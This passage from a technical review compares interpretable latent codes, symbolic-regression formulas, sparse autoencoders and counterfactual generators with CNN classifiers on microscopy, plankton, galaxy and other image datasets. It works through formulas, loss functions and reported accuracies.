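The formulas came from symbolic regression, a search for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. The program begins with many candidate formulas built from the four dimensions, constants and operations such as multiplication, squares and sines. It keeps the better ones, changes them at random and repeats, with a penalty for length. For half of the formulas, the team measured the fit with the hinge loss

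$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - y f(z)\right)$$

where $y$ is +1 for metaphase and −1 for interphase. The loss is zero once the score $f(z)$ lies on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The other half were fitted to the scores of the sparse networks.

The supplement to *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning* lists 20 formulas, with accuracies from 96.9% to 97.8%. One that reached 97.4% is

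$$f(z) = (z_{29} - z_3)\left(|z_{17}| + z_{21}^2\right) - 2.88$$

A score of zero or more means metaphase, and a negative score means interphase. Dimension 29 rises as the nucleus gets smaller and dimension 3 rises as it gets larger, so the first bracket is high for small nuclei. Dimension 17 measures stretching along the horizontal or vertical axis and dimension 21 measures stretching along the diagonals, so the second bracket is high for elongated nuclei. A small, elongated nucleus with $z_{29} = 1.5$, $z_3 = -1$, $z_{17} = 1.5$ and $z_{21} = 0.5$ has a score of $2.5 \times 1.75 - 2.88 \approx 1.5$, which means metaphase. If the same nucleus were perfectly round, the second bracket would be zero and the score would be −2.88, which means interphase.

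A reader can also find faults in the formula without running any experiment. It uses the absolute value of one stretching dimension and the square of the other. If both have the same scale, a nucleus with a horizontal stretch of 2 contributes 2 to the second bracket, but the same nucleus turned by 45 degrees contributes 4. With a first bracket of 1, the score is −0.88 before the turn and 1.12 after it. Soelistyo and Lowe required that the picture's orientation not affect the answer, but this formula meets that requirement only roughly. Other formulas on their list avoid the problem by squaring both dimensions.

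Equally accurate formulas can also disagree about the biology. Another one with 97.4% accuracy adds its terms instead of multiplying them:

$$f(z) = 2.32|z_{17}| + z_{21}^2 + 4.46z_{29} - 3.16(0.56z_3 + 1)^2 - 6.15$$

For a perfectly round but very small nucleus, with $z_{29} = 2$ and $z_3 = -1.8$, this formula gives about 2.8, which means metaphase. The other formula gives −2.88 for every perfectly round nucleus, whatever its size. Under both formulas, metaphase nuclei tend to be smaller and more elongated, but a biologist would get different answers from them about whether roundness alone rules out metaphase.

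Only the last step of the pipeline is this transparent. The encoder that computes $z_{29}$ from the pixels is still a convolutional network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Soelistyo and Lowe tested blank images, which microscopes sometimes produce by mistake, and all the formulas they examined classified them as "interphase". They traced this to the values of the size dimensions, but could only speculate about why the encoder produced those values.

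### Where the missing accuracy went

Let $A_{\text{CNN}}$ be the accuracy of the CNN, $A_{\text{code}}$ the accuracy of a classifier on the whole code, and $A_{\text{kept}}$ the accuracy after someone or something has dropped part of the code. The total cost is

$$A_{\text{CNN}} - A_{\text{kept}} = \left(A_{\text{CNN}} - A_{\text{code}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{code}} - A_{\text{kept}}\right)$$

In both studies, most of the accuracy loss came from using fewer or different dimensions, not from compressing the pictures. For the sparse networks in the cell study, compression accounted for 0.7 points of the loss and the change in dimensions for 2.0. In the fish study, the corresponding losses with the Gaussian process classifier were about 1 and 20 points, if we count the 14 most relevant dimensions as the whole code.

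Whether a loss of accuracy matters depends on its cause. A code that drops real information about the object makes the classifier worse. Accuracy can also fall because a researcher removed a cue that predicts the label but should not count as a reason for it. In that case, the lower accuracy is a better estimate of how well the remaining features work.

Soelistyo and Lowe believe that most of their loss in accuracy was of the second kind. To test this, they attacked the dense network by moving each dimension, except the four for size and shape, by 1 in whichever direction increased the network's loss. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69%. In the decoded pictures, neighbouring cells shrank or vanished when the prediction changed from interphase to metaphase, and new ones appeared when it changed the other way. The dense network had evidently learned that cells with few neighbours are more likely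 to be in metaphase. The team's explanation is that these cells divide only after adding a certain volume, so cells about to divide tend to be large and have more space around them.

The attack proves that the network used the neighbours, but not how much they added to its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it moved 28 dimensions at once in the most damaging directions. The sparse networks also had only 23 weights, compared with 1,040 in the dense one, which could explain some of the loss. The team had chosen the pruning settings to maximise the sum of accuracy and sparsity, so a setting that lost a point of accuracy scored higher if it removed more than an extra 1% of the weights. Training a dense network on only the four size and shape dimensions would separate the two explanations. If it reached 97%, the other two points came from the dropped dimensions.

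Dropping the 28 dimensions did not remove all information about the neighbouring cells either. In traversals of dimension 3, one of the four that remained, the central nucleus got smaller as the surrounding cells became more crowded.

Crowding differs from a pin in a fish because it is a real property of the cells, and someone who only wanted to count the dividing cells in a dish might be glad to use it. Soelistyo and Lowe excluded it because they were asking about the chromatin of the central cell. Whether losing the two points of accuracy is a useful correction or just a loss therefore depends on what the classifier is for.

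Some of the CNN's extra 0.7 points of accuracy may come from unwanted cues. Small changes to the pixels fooled the CNN much more easily than they fooled the classifiers trained on the VAE's code. These changes were scattered across the image and did not noticeably alter the nucleus in the VAE's reconstruction. The CNN may have used patterns like these, which the code left out without anyone deciding to remove them.

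The best way to tell the two kinds of loss apart is to test the networks on pictures in which the suspect cue no longer predicts the label. For the cells, these could be interphase and metaphase pictures with equally crowded surroundings. If the accuracy of the CNN and the dense network then fell to about 97%, the sparse networks would have lost nothing of value. If it stayed near 99%, the sparse networks would be missing information about the nucleus itself.

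### Larger gaps on other images

Metaphase is easy to recognise by size and shape, so it is a favourable case for a short code. Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, tried ten-dimensional codes on four harder datasets: two of plankton, one of yeast vacuoles (storage compartments inside the cell) and one of human cervical cells.

Their method starts from DINO, a self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs, which computes 768 features for each picture. They trained a VAE on the DINO features of artificial shapes, using pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one known factor, such as colour, texture or size. Through this weak supervision, the researchers know which factor each dimension encodes. They then continued training the VAE on the microscope pictures, without labels. To measure how much accuracy was lost by using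 the short code, they trained the same classifiers on all 768 DINO features.

*Self-Learning Microfluidic Platform for Single-Cell Imaging and Classification in Flow* (Constantinou, Jendrusch and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately cells can be classified from a code with few labels or none. The team photographed three species of yeast as the cells flowed past a microscope and trained a FactorVAE with ten dimensions. One species tended to clump and clog the channels, which left few pictures of it, so the team classified only the other two. K-means clustering divided the codes into two groups by distance, without labels, and the groups matched the species for 74% of the cells. With ten labelled cells per species, a support vector machine (SVM) reached 88%.

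The table lists these results. Code sizes count only the dimensions the classifier used, and the accuracies for the plankton, vacuoles and cervical cells come from a small neural network.

| Study | Images | Classes | Code size | Classifier | Labelled training images | Accuracy with code (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soelistyo and Lowe | Cell stages | 2 | 32 | Dense network | about 7,200 | 99.0 | 99.7 (CNN) |
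| Soelistyo and Lowe | Cell stages | 2 | 4 | Formula | about 7,200 | 97.4 | 99.7 (CNN) |
| Dapueto and colleagues | Plankton, lensless microscope | 10 | 10 | Neural network | about 5,100 | 94.6 | 99.5 (DINO) |
| Dapueto and colleagues | Yeast vacuoles | 4 | 10 | Neural network | 775 | 90.0 | 97.5 (DINO) |
| Dapueto and colleagues | Cervical cells | 5 | 10 | Neural network | about 3,200 | 73.0 | 95.0 (DINO) |
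| Dapueto and colleagues | Plankton, WHOI | 15 | 10 | Neural network | not stated | 63.2 | 97.2 (DINO) |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Yeast species | 2 | 10 | k-means | 0 | 74 | – |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Yeast species | 2 | 10 | SVM | 20 | 88 | – |

The accuracy gap ranges from under one point to 34. The largest gap, on the WHOI plankton, depends partly on the classifier. It falls to 24 points when boosted decision trees replace the neural network. Because DINO learned without labels, these four rows measure the accuracy lost by compressing to ten dimensions, not by learning without labels.

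*Characterization of Residual Morphological Substructure Using Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Mantha, McIntosh et al., 2026) compared a supervised CNN directly with a VAE, but reported an accuracy only for the CNN. It used Hubble images of 10,046 galaxies, from which astronomers had subtracted the best-fitting smooth model of each galaxy. The remaining light can reveal spiral arms or traces of a collision. People had sorted these residual images into five classes. The CNN classified 75% of the test images correctly, and 91% of those with no visible structure left.

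The team compared the two models by plotting the main directions of variation in their features. In both, the first direction followed the strength of the leftover light. The CNN's features separated galaxies with strong leftover light from clean ones, while the VAE's features formed a continuous cloud in which the classes overlapped. But the plots show the training galaxies, whose labels the CNN had learned. The CNN was about 95% accurate on its training images and only 75% on new ones, so it would probably separate new galaxies less neatly. The work also dates from 2019 and 2020, and Mantha released it later without peer review.

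### What determines the size of the gap

Code size explains less of the accuracy gap than one might expect. Mantha and colleagues gave both models 512 features, and the VAE still separated the classes less well. Dapueto and colleagues used ten dimensions throughout, yet found gaps ranging from 5 to 34 points. Making a code longer also stops helping at some point. *Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision* (2025) uses 35 dimensions for its VAE because the distributions of any further dimensions began to match the prior, which means they carried almost no information about the galaxy.

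It matters more whether the model reconstructs the details that distinguish the classes. A reconstruction loss favours whatever changes the most pixels. When Dapueto and colleagues trained ten-dimensional codes on the raw pictures instead of the DINO features, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 75.5% on the lensless plankton and from 90.0% to 62.8% on the vacuoles. The codes were equally short, but the VAE was reconstructing different inputs. DINO had already reduced the importance of many pixel differences that do not help to tell objects apart.

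This improvement makes the code harder to inspect. A decoder trained on DINO features produces 768 numbers instead of a picture, so nobody can look at a traversal directly. Dapueto and colleagues relied on the dimension names from the artificial shapes and checked some of them against measurements of the lensless plankton. The size dimension correlated at −0.91 with the measured area, and the colour dimension at −0.72 with the average amount of red. The shape dimension matched the chosen measure of shape less well.

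Subtle class differences make the problem worse. In the cell study, a formula that used only dimension 29, a measure of size, was right 91% of the time. Soelistyo and Lowe expect the same code to be inadequate for separating interphase from prometaphase, the stage just before metaphase, because the two stages differ mainly in texture and none of the 32 dimensions encoded the texture of the nucleus. No later choice of dimensions could recover the missing texture information.

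The cervical cells are a similar case. A classifier using hand-designed measurements had reached 78.9% accuracy, about six points more than the ten-dimensional code. Dapueto and colleagues point out that their code describes each cell as a whole, whereas such measurements treat the nucleus and the surrounding cytoplasm separately. The measurements already have names, so on this set the learned code was less accurate and no easier to interpret.

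The number of labels also matters. In the cell study, the VAE had about 300 times as many pictures as the CNN because it needed no labels, so a short code should be most competitive when labels are scarce. The yeast study shows that 20 labels can be enough for a useful classifier, but Constantinou and colleagues did not train a CNN on the same 20 cells, so we don't know how much worse it would have done. They also describe the labelled cells as a representative set, so 20 cells picked at random might have given a lower score.

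Labels also helped in the yeast study because clustering has no information about which differences matter. One dimension of the code tracked how well the cell was in focus, and another tracked how elongated it was. K-means used both to group the cells, although only shape is a property of the yeast. Many of its errors were small, blurred cells of the round species or blurred, rounded cells of the rod-shaped species, which even experts find hard to classify. A classifier trained on a few labels can learn to give less weight to focus.

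### Adding a label term to the autoencoder

If a code leaves out subtle differences because they hardly affect the reconstruction, an obvious remedy is to reward it for keeping them. Tsutsumi, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning approach for morphological feature extraction based on variational auto-encoder*, did this with the lower jaws of six primate families and one family of seals. Their Morpho-VAE attaches a small classifier to the code and trains everything together on the loss

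$$E_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\left(E_{\text{Rec}} + E_{\text{Reg}}\right) + \alpha E_C$$

Here $E_{\text{Rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, $E_{\text{Reg}}$ is the KL term, and $E_C$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted and true family. With $\alpha = 0$, the model is an ordinary VAE. The team chose $\alpha = 0.1$, which made the classification loss low and hardly changed the other terms.

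Even a label weight of 0.1 can strongly affect what a hybrid encodes, because the reconstruction error is averaged over all pixels. In the earlier example, the leaf veins add 0.8 to the squared error of a picture with 4,096 pixels, and the change of light adds 10.24. If a hybrid averages the squared error, encoding the veins lowers the weighted reconstruction loss by only $0.9 \times 0.8/4{,}096 \approx 0.0002$, and encoding the light lowers it by about 0.002. But if two equally common varieties differ only in their veins, encoding the veins can also lower the weighted label loss by up to $0.1 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.07$. Encoding the veins can then lower the total loss by about 30 times as much as encoding the light.

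The Morpho-VAE compressed three views of each jaw to just three dimensions. Its median accuracy was 90% on the validation pictures, which the team also used for tuning. Always guessing the largest family would be right for about 59% of the 147 jaws. To measure how well the code separated the families, the team computed for each pair

$$\text{CSI}_{ij} = \frac{\delta_i + \delta_j}{\Delta_{ij}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the typical distance of a jaw from the centre of its family and $\Delta_{ij}$ the distance between the two centres. Averaging each family's worst value gave 0.80 for the Morpho-VAE on test pictures, 1.60 for an ordinary VAE and 2.60 for principal components, where lower is better.

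Tsutsumi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the Morpho-VAE, the only model that received the labels. They therefore retrained the models without one of the families and measured how well each model's code separated that family from the other six. The Morpho-VAE still did better in most cases, so the differences between jaws that it learned from the labels also apply to an unfamiliar family.

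This design keeps the decoder, so people can still inspect the code. The angle between two projections at the back of the jaw changed along the main direction of variation, and a third projection grew along the next. Saliency maps marked the same projections, where jaw-closing muscles attach. When the team cropped the two upper projections out of the pictures, both reconstruction and classification failed.

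Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, went a step further and divided the code into two parts. The classifier receives only $z_1$, while the decoder uses both $z_1$ and $z_2$. Training maximises

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - (1-\beta) D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,q(z|x)\right) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y|z_1)\right]$$

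The first two terms are those of a VAE. The third keeps the code computed with the label $y$ close to the code computed from the picture alone, because new pictures come without labels. The last rewards correct labels.

With this division, a person can change $z_2$ to see what the classifier ignores. For a handwritten 3, changing $z_2$ altered the widths of the upper and lower curves but not the predicted digit. Changing $z_1$ turned the 3 into other digits, which shows what would have led to a different answer.

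Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's best version classified 98.2% of handwritten digits correctly, 90.8% of house numbers and 73.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, but Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez had not optimised their networks for accuracy, so the difference is not a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by making the code inspectable. In their experiments, raising β from 0.01 to 0.9 to give reconstruction more weight lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on the house numbers. They suggest that the conflict between reconstruction and classification may grow with the difficulty of the task.

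Some hybrids produce dimensions whose meaning depends on the class. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025), one dimension moves the point where the strokes of a 4 or a 9 meet, and another changes the size of the lower loop in a 3, 5 or 8. These descriptions are precise, but someone who inspected the first dimension using only pictures of a 3 could easily miss its meaning.

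None of these hybrids is unsupervised. In the fish study, the labels trained only the final classifier and could not alter the GP-LVM's dimensions. In a hybrid, the label loss also changes the encoder's weights, so the labels affect what the code contains. The label loss would reward the encoder, as it would a CNN, for recording pins that were more common at one lake, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's division would place them in $z_1$, among the features that the classifier uses. The decoder might then make the pins visible in a traversal, but a person would still have to notice and remove them.

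## Can the features of a trained classifier be separated and inspected too?

One argument for latent codes is that a biologist can inspect every dimension of a code, whereas the features of a CNN classifier stay hidden. In the plant study, Wöber and colleagues had only saliency maps for interpreting the CNN. Researchers now have tools that split a trained network's activations into separate features or generate pictures of what the network responds to. If these tools work, a biologist could keep the accuracy of a CNN and still inspect its features.

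### How a sparse autoencoder splits a mixed unit

Many units in a trained classifier respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting units one by one is not enough to separate the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the units' activations with a larger set of features, each of which is a direction in activation space.

The researcher first runs many images through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations $h$ of one layer. The SAE's encoder turns each $h$ into a longer list of numbers, often eight or more times as long, and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few that remain:

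$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\right), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is close to the average activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$. An older version keeps every positive entry but adds a penalty for their total size:

$$L = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

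Suppose that a layer in a fish classifier has only two units, and that unit 1 responds both to pins and to dark spots on the skin. Relative to the average, a photograph with a pin gives the activations (1.6, 1.2) and one with a spot gives (1.6, −1.2). Unit 1 has the same value in both. An SAE with three features might learn the directions

$$d_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad d_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6), \qquad d_3 = (-1,\ 0)$$

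If the encoder uses the same directions, the pin photograph scores $1.6 \times 0.8 + 1.2 \times 0.6 = 2.0$ on feature 1, 0.56 on feature 2 and −1.6 on feature 3. With $k = 1$, only feature 1 stays active, and the reconstruction $2.0 \times (0.8, 0.6)$ equals the original vector, (1.6, 1.2). The spot photograph activates feature 2 in the same way, so pins and spots now have separate features.

The limit on active features produces the split. Features that copied the two units would need both numbers to rebuild the pin photograph. With $k = 1$, they would lose the 1.2, giving a squared error of 1.44. In the older version, their penalty would be $2.8\lambda$ instead of $2.0\lambda$. A classifier's own loss, by contrast, does not depend on how its features are mixed.

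This works only if pins and spots also occur separately. If every pinned fish had a spot, the activations would always be (3.2, 0), and a single feature for both would reconstruct them perfectly.

An SAE is an unsupervised method of the kind the fish and plant studies recommended. Like an image autoencoder, it represents data with unobserved numbers and learns to map them back to the data, but its data are activations instead of pixels. It has no prior, and its code is long with few active entries instead of short. Applying an SAE to a CNN therefore means using a method without labels to inspect features learned from labels. The SAE still mainly captures whatever causes the largest differences in its input, but when that input comes from a classifier, soil affects the result only as far as the classifier responds to it.

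### Curves and landing gear

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the classifier that contains the cat-and-car unit described earlier. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third came from the SAE's settings and was not a real feature of the network.

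Another unit, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complicated line patterns. Gorton also found SAE features that detect curves at orientations no single unit covered, and confirmed them with artificial curves of known angle and radius. Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic test.

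Curves are much simpler than the traits a biologist would want to name. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) looked at the last layers of a classifier, where features should be closer to whole parts of an object. The classifier, a recent type of CNN called ConvNeXt, identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its final feature map has 7 × 7 positions with 768 values each. The SAE turned the values at each position into 8,192 features, from which it reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the original values.

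Sharma inspected the 100 features with the strongest responses and picked eight that seemed to show recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight matched its part exactly. For example, the landing-gear feature also responded to the area around the engine, and its 50 strongest responses all came from Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" might be as good a name for it as "landing gear".

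Sharma then tested whether these features mattered to the classifier. In one test, he blurred the photograph in an area of up to 3 × 3 positions around the place where a feature responded most strongly. In the other, he set the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives averages over the eight features, with 50 pictures for each.

| Change | Drop in the score of the correct class | Predictions changed (%) |
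|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's region | 4.50 | 22.0 |
| Blur a random region | 1.07 | 4.5 |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0 |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0 |

The blurring shows that the features point to parts of the picture that the classifier needs. But it removes everything in the region, not just the property the feature is supposed to represent, and a random region may contain more sky and less aircraft. Setting the feature to zero tests the feature itself, and this changed none of the 400 predictions. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for an aircraft type being spread over several features and positions. So finding "landing gear" on the list shows where some of the evidence lies, but does not explain the decision.

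### Checking the features against human descriptions

Eight hand-picked features can't show how good a whole dictionary is. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two sets of photographs that people had already described. One shows birds, with 312 annotated attributes such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and the other shows everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. Neither network learned from class labels, so the results apply to SAEs on vision networks in general and only indirectly to supervised CNNs.

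For each attribute, the team used the F1-score to find the features whose activity best matched the set of pictures annotated with that attribute. An SAE may divide one attribute among several features, so they allowed groups of up to three and counted a group as active if any member was. Suppose 100 birds have a spotted breast. A feature that responds to 50 of them and to no other bird has an F1-score of 0.67. If a second feature responds to another 40 of them and to 10 birds without spots, the pair has an F1-score of 0.90.

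A good match may still come from something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as the kind of tree in which spotted birds sit. The team therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. An image generator changed a plain breast into a spotted one, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and people checked the results. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

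where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the activity of the features matched to the new attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that disappeared. If the "spotted" features always switched on and the "plain" ones always switched off, the score would be $1-(-1) = 2$.

The trained SAEs passed a basic check, because both scores were clearly lower for an SAE with random weights and for random activations. The score on edited pictures dropped almost to zero in these controls. But every SAE scored well below simple classifiers, one per attribute, trained on the network's full output with the human labels. The networks therefore contain information about the birds that the SAEs did not isolate in their features.

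More features were not always better either. With one common type of SAE, the features matched the bird attributes better as their number grew to 2,048, but their response to the edited pictures peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries evidently contained more features that coincide with an attribute without depending on it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

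Some widely used measures failed the same check. One, which rates a feature by how similar the pictures that activate it most strongly are, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random ones. Another, which measures how well the SAE preserves the network's neighbourhoods of similar pictures, gave the untrained SAE the higher score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt about SAEs in general. SAEs with one part fixed at random values, or allowed to move only slightly from them, did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests of reconstruction and interpretability. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's real features.

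Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues reported a more pessimistic result in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They measured whether an explanation of a feature lets someone predict when the feature will respond, using a language model in place of the person. For each feature, they took ten pictures that activated it strongly, divided each into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every patch. The language model received the captions and activations for five of the pictures and wrote an explanation, such as "branches". It then used the explanation to predict the activations in the other five pictures and in five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

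Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and image set, the SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero in the setup tested, so the method alone did not produce the higher scores.

The features may be less obscure than this suggests. The captions lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may be due to the captioner. Some of their SAEs were also hardly sparse, with about half of all features active at a time in one type and about a fifth in another. The type with under 1% active scored between 0.28 and 0.43, which included the best results.

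The team also asked 16 people to do the same task for two features. Across 14 pictures, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.13 to 0.87, is too wide to show how well the method reflects human understanding. The people did worse than the model on both features, averaging 0.51 against 0.66 for "branches" and 0.63 against 0.88 for "water".

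### Classifying and steering with the features

If an SAE lost much of the information about a picture in a network's output, a classifier trained on the SAE's features should be less accurate than one trained on the output itself. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the final outputs of three networks and on SAE features of the same outputs. ResNet, the supervised CNN among the three, had been trained on ImageNet's labels. They trained the linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent on new photographs, pencil sketches, and artistic versions such as paintings and cartoons.

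| Network | Features | Photographs | Sketches | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 83.2 | 62.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 | SAE | 83.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | Original | 79.7 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| CLIP | SAE | 81.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | Original | 80.1 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| ResNet | SAE | 78.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 |

For ResNet, the SAE lowered accuracy on all three, but the loss of about two points on ordinary photographs is smaller than most of the gaps reported for short latent codes. However, these SAEs had eight times as many features as the network's own output. That makes many thousands of features, too many for a person to look through in an afternoon, as they could with 14 dimensions.

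Olson and colleagues also checked whether features correspond to natural groups of classes, using a measure called coverage. A feature that responds to every kind of whale in ImageNet and to nothing else has a coverage of 1. In DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original units. The SAEs therefore found groupings that chance does not explain, including sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. Only about one SAE feature in a thousand scored this high, but the measure would miss a feature for a fin or a stripe. It also automatically gives a coverage of 1 to any feature that responds to a single class.

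Steering means changing a network's activations to alter its output. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered CLIP by multiplying each picture's active SAE features by a factor $\gamma > 1$ and adding the resulting change, scaled by $\lambda$, to CLIP's activations. The method used no labels and raised accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points, from 63.96% to 68.08% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

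The result says little about individual features, as the team's own formula makes clear. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha(h-b) + \alpha(\hat{h}-h)$$

If the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, the last term is zero. The method then only moves each picture further from the average picture, which can be done without an SAE.

Replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions usually lowered accuracy. On one set of small photographs, it fell from 57% to below 40%. The team also tried strengthening only the features typical of similar pictures from the same class. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by 21.44 points when they used the true labels of those similar pictures. They took this as a sign that reconstruction and prediction often need different features. But the same procedure without an SAE gained 20.16 points,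 so nearly all the improvement came from the labelled pictures.

### Generating what the classifier responds to

Someone still has to name each SAE feature, and the images that activate it most strongly may differ in many ways at once. An alternative is to train a generator that can change one property of an image, so that a person can see how both the image and the classifier's score change. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by a team at Google, introduced StylEx, which does this for a trained classifier.

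StylEx has an encoder that compresses a picture $x$ and a generator that rebuilds it as $x'$ from the code and the classifier's output $C(x)$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\left(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\right)$$

The first term rewards pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third is the reconstruction error. The fourth penalises differences between the classifier's probabilities for the rebuilt picture and for the original. An ordinary autoencoder may omit a small sign of disease because it covers few pixels, but here the omission would change the classifier's output and so raise the loss.

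The generator has many "style" values, each of which controls some aspect of the picture. A search program takes pictures that the classifier does not assign to the class of interest, raises and lowers each style value, and picks the one whose change increases the classifier's score for that class most on average. It makes that change, sets aside the pictures that the classifier now assigns to the class, and repeats the search on the rest.

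The team tested whether people could recognise the resulting features. Participants saw two animations of one feature, then chose which of two further animations showed the same feature, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method picked features from a generator trained without the classifier. The team also measured how often changing up to ten features altered the classifier's decision, both when the generator was trained with the classifier and when it was trained without it. All figures are percentages.

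| Classifier | Correct answers, StylEx | Correct answers, comparison | Decisions changed | Decisions changed, generator trained without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96 | 78 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Perceived age | 98 | 85 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 92 | 91 | 91.2 | 58.2 |
| Cats or dogs | 93 | 65 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 66.7 | 18.9 |
| Disease in retinal images | – | – | 100 | 0.0 |

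The generator hardly needed the classifier for faces, but it did for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Without the classifier, the retina generator produced only healthy eyes. This supports the earlier point that reconstruction alone can miss what a specialist cares about.

A different group of participants described single features in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's most important feature. Glasses do not make a person older, so this is a cue the classifier had learned from its photographs. The team stresses that StylEx explains the classifier, not the true label. For leaves, however, the main features matched known signs of disease.

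But the visible change may not always cause the change in score. The generator could satisfy the last term of the loss partly with faint patterns that people can't see, like the changes in adversarial examples. Someone watching a spot grow on a leaf would then credit the spot with an effect that these patterns caused. Measuring the spots in real photographs and comparing them with the classifier's scores would help to rule this out.

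DISCOVER takes a similar approach to medical images. It comes from the laboratory of Assaf Zaritsky, who also worked on the melanoma study, and was first used on embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a classifier could judge embryo quality about as well as a human expert but did not show which features it used. According to Americans for BGU, which supports the researchers' university, DISCOVER could characterise the embryo features that mattered most to the classifier's decision.

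*DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024) applies DISCOVER, an autoencoder with six loss terms, to ordinary photographs. Two of the terms make the reconstructions realistic, and one keeps the classifier's score the same after reconstruction. The other three push the latent dimensions to be uncorrelated and tie a few of them to the classifier's score. A researcher then needs to inspect only those few, by shifting each up or down by three standard deviations.

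For a VGG-19 network that distinguished cats from dogs, the three main dimensions changed nose size, muzzle area and face length. For a classifier of men's and women's faces, they changed the cheeks and jaw, the eyebrows and hair, and the darkness of the eyes. A Grad-CAM map could have marked the nose but would not have shown that its size mattered. In these two experiments, Rotem and Zaritsky named the dimensions themselves and did not test whether other people would choose the same names. Making dimensions uncorrelated can also mix traits that vary together, as face length and nose size probably do.

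### From finding a feature to removing it

In the fish study, a classifier that received only pin-free dimensions could not use the pin. No list of features from an SAE or a generator gives that assurance about a CNN, which may use pins even if none appears on the list. In StylEx, ten features changed only a quarter of the cat-and-dog decisions, and 40 changed 94%. An SAE leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct, and it may also miss features because of where the researcher applied it. Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches of two InceptionV1 layers and later found that many features are spread across branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports progress on this but says that understanding the whole network needs more work.

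If a pin does appear, the CNN goes on using it until someone intervenes. With an SAE, a researcher can subtract the feature from the activations,

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

and pass the result to the next layer. But other features may also respond to the pin, and Sharma's experiment shows how little a single deletion can do. Kauffmann and colleagues had more success when they removed a group of text-sensitive feature maps from CLIP and made it less vulnerable to logos.

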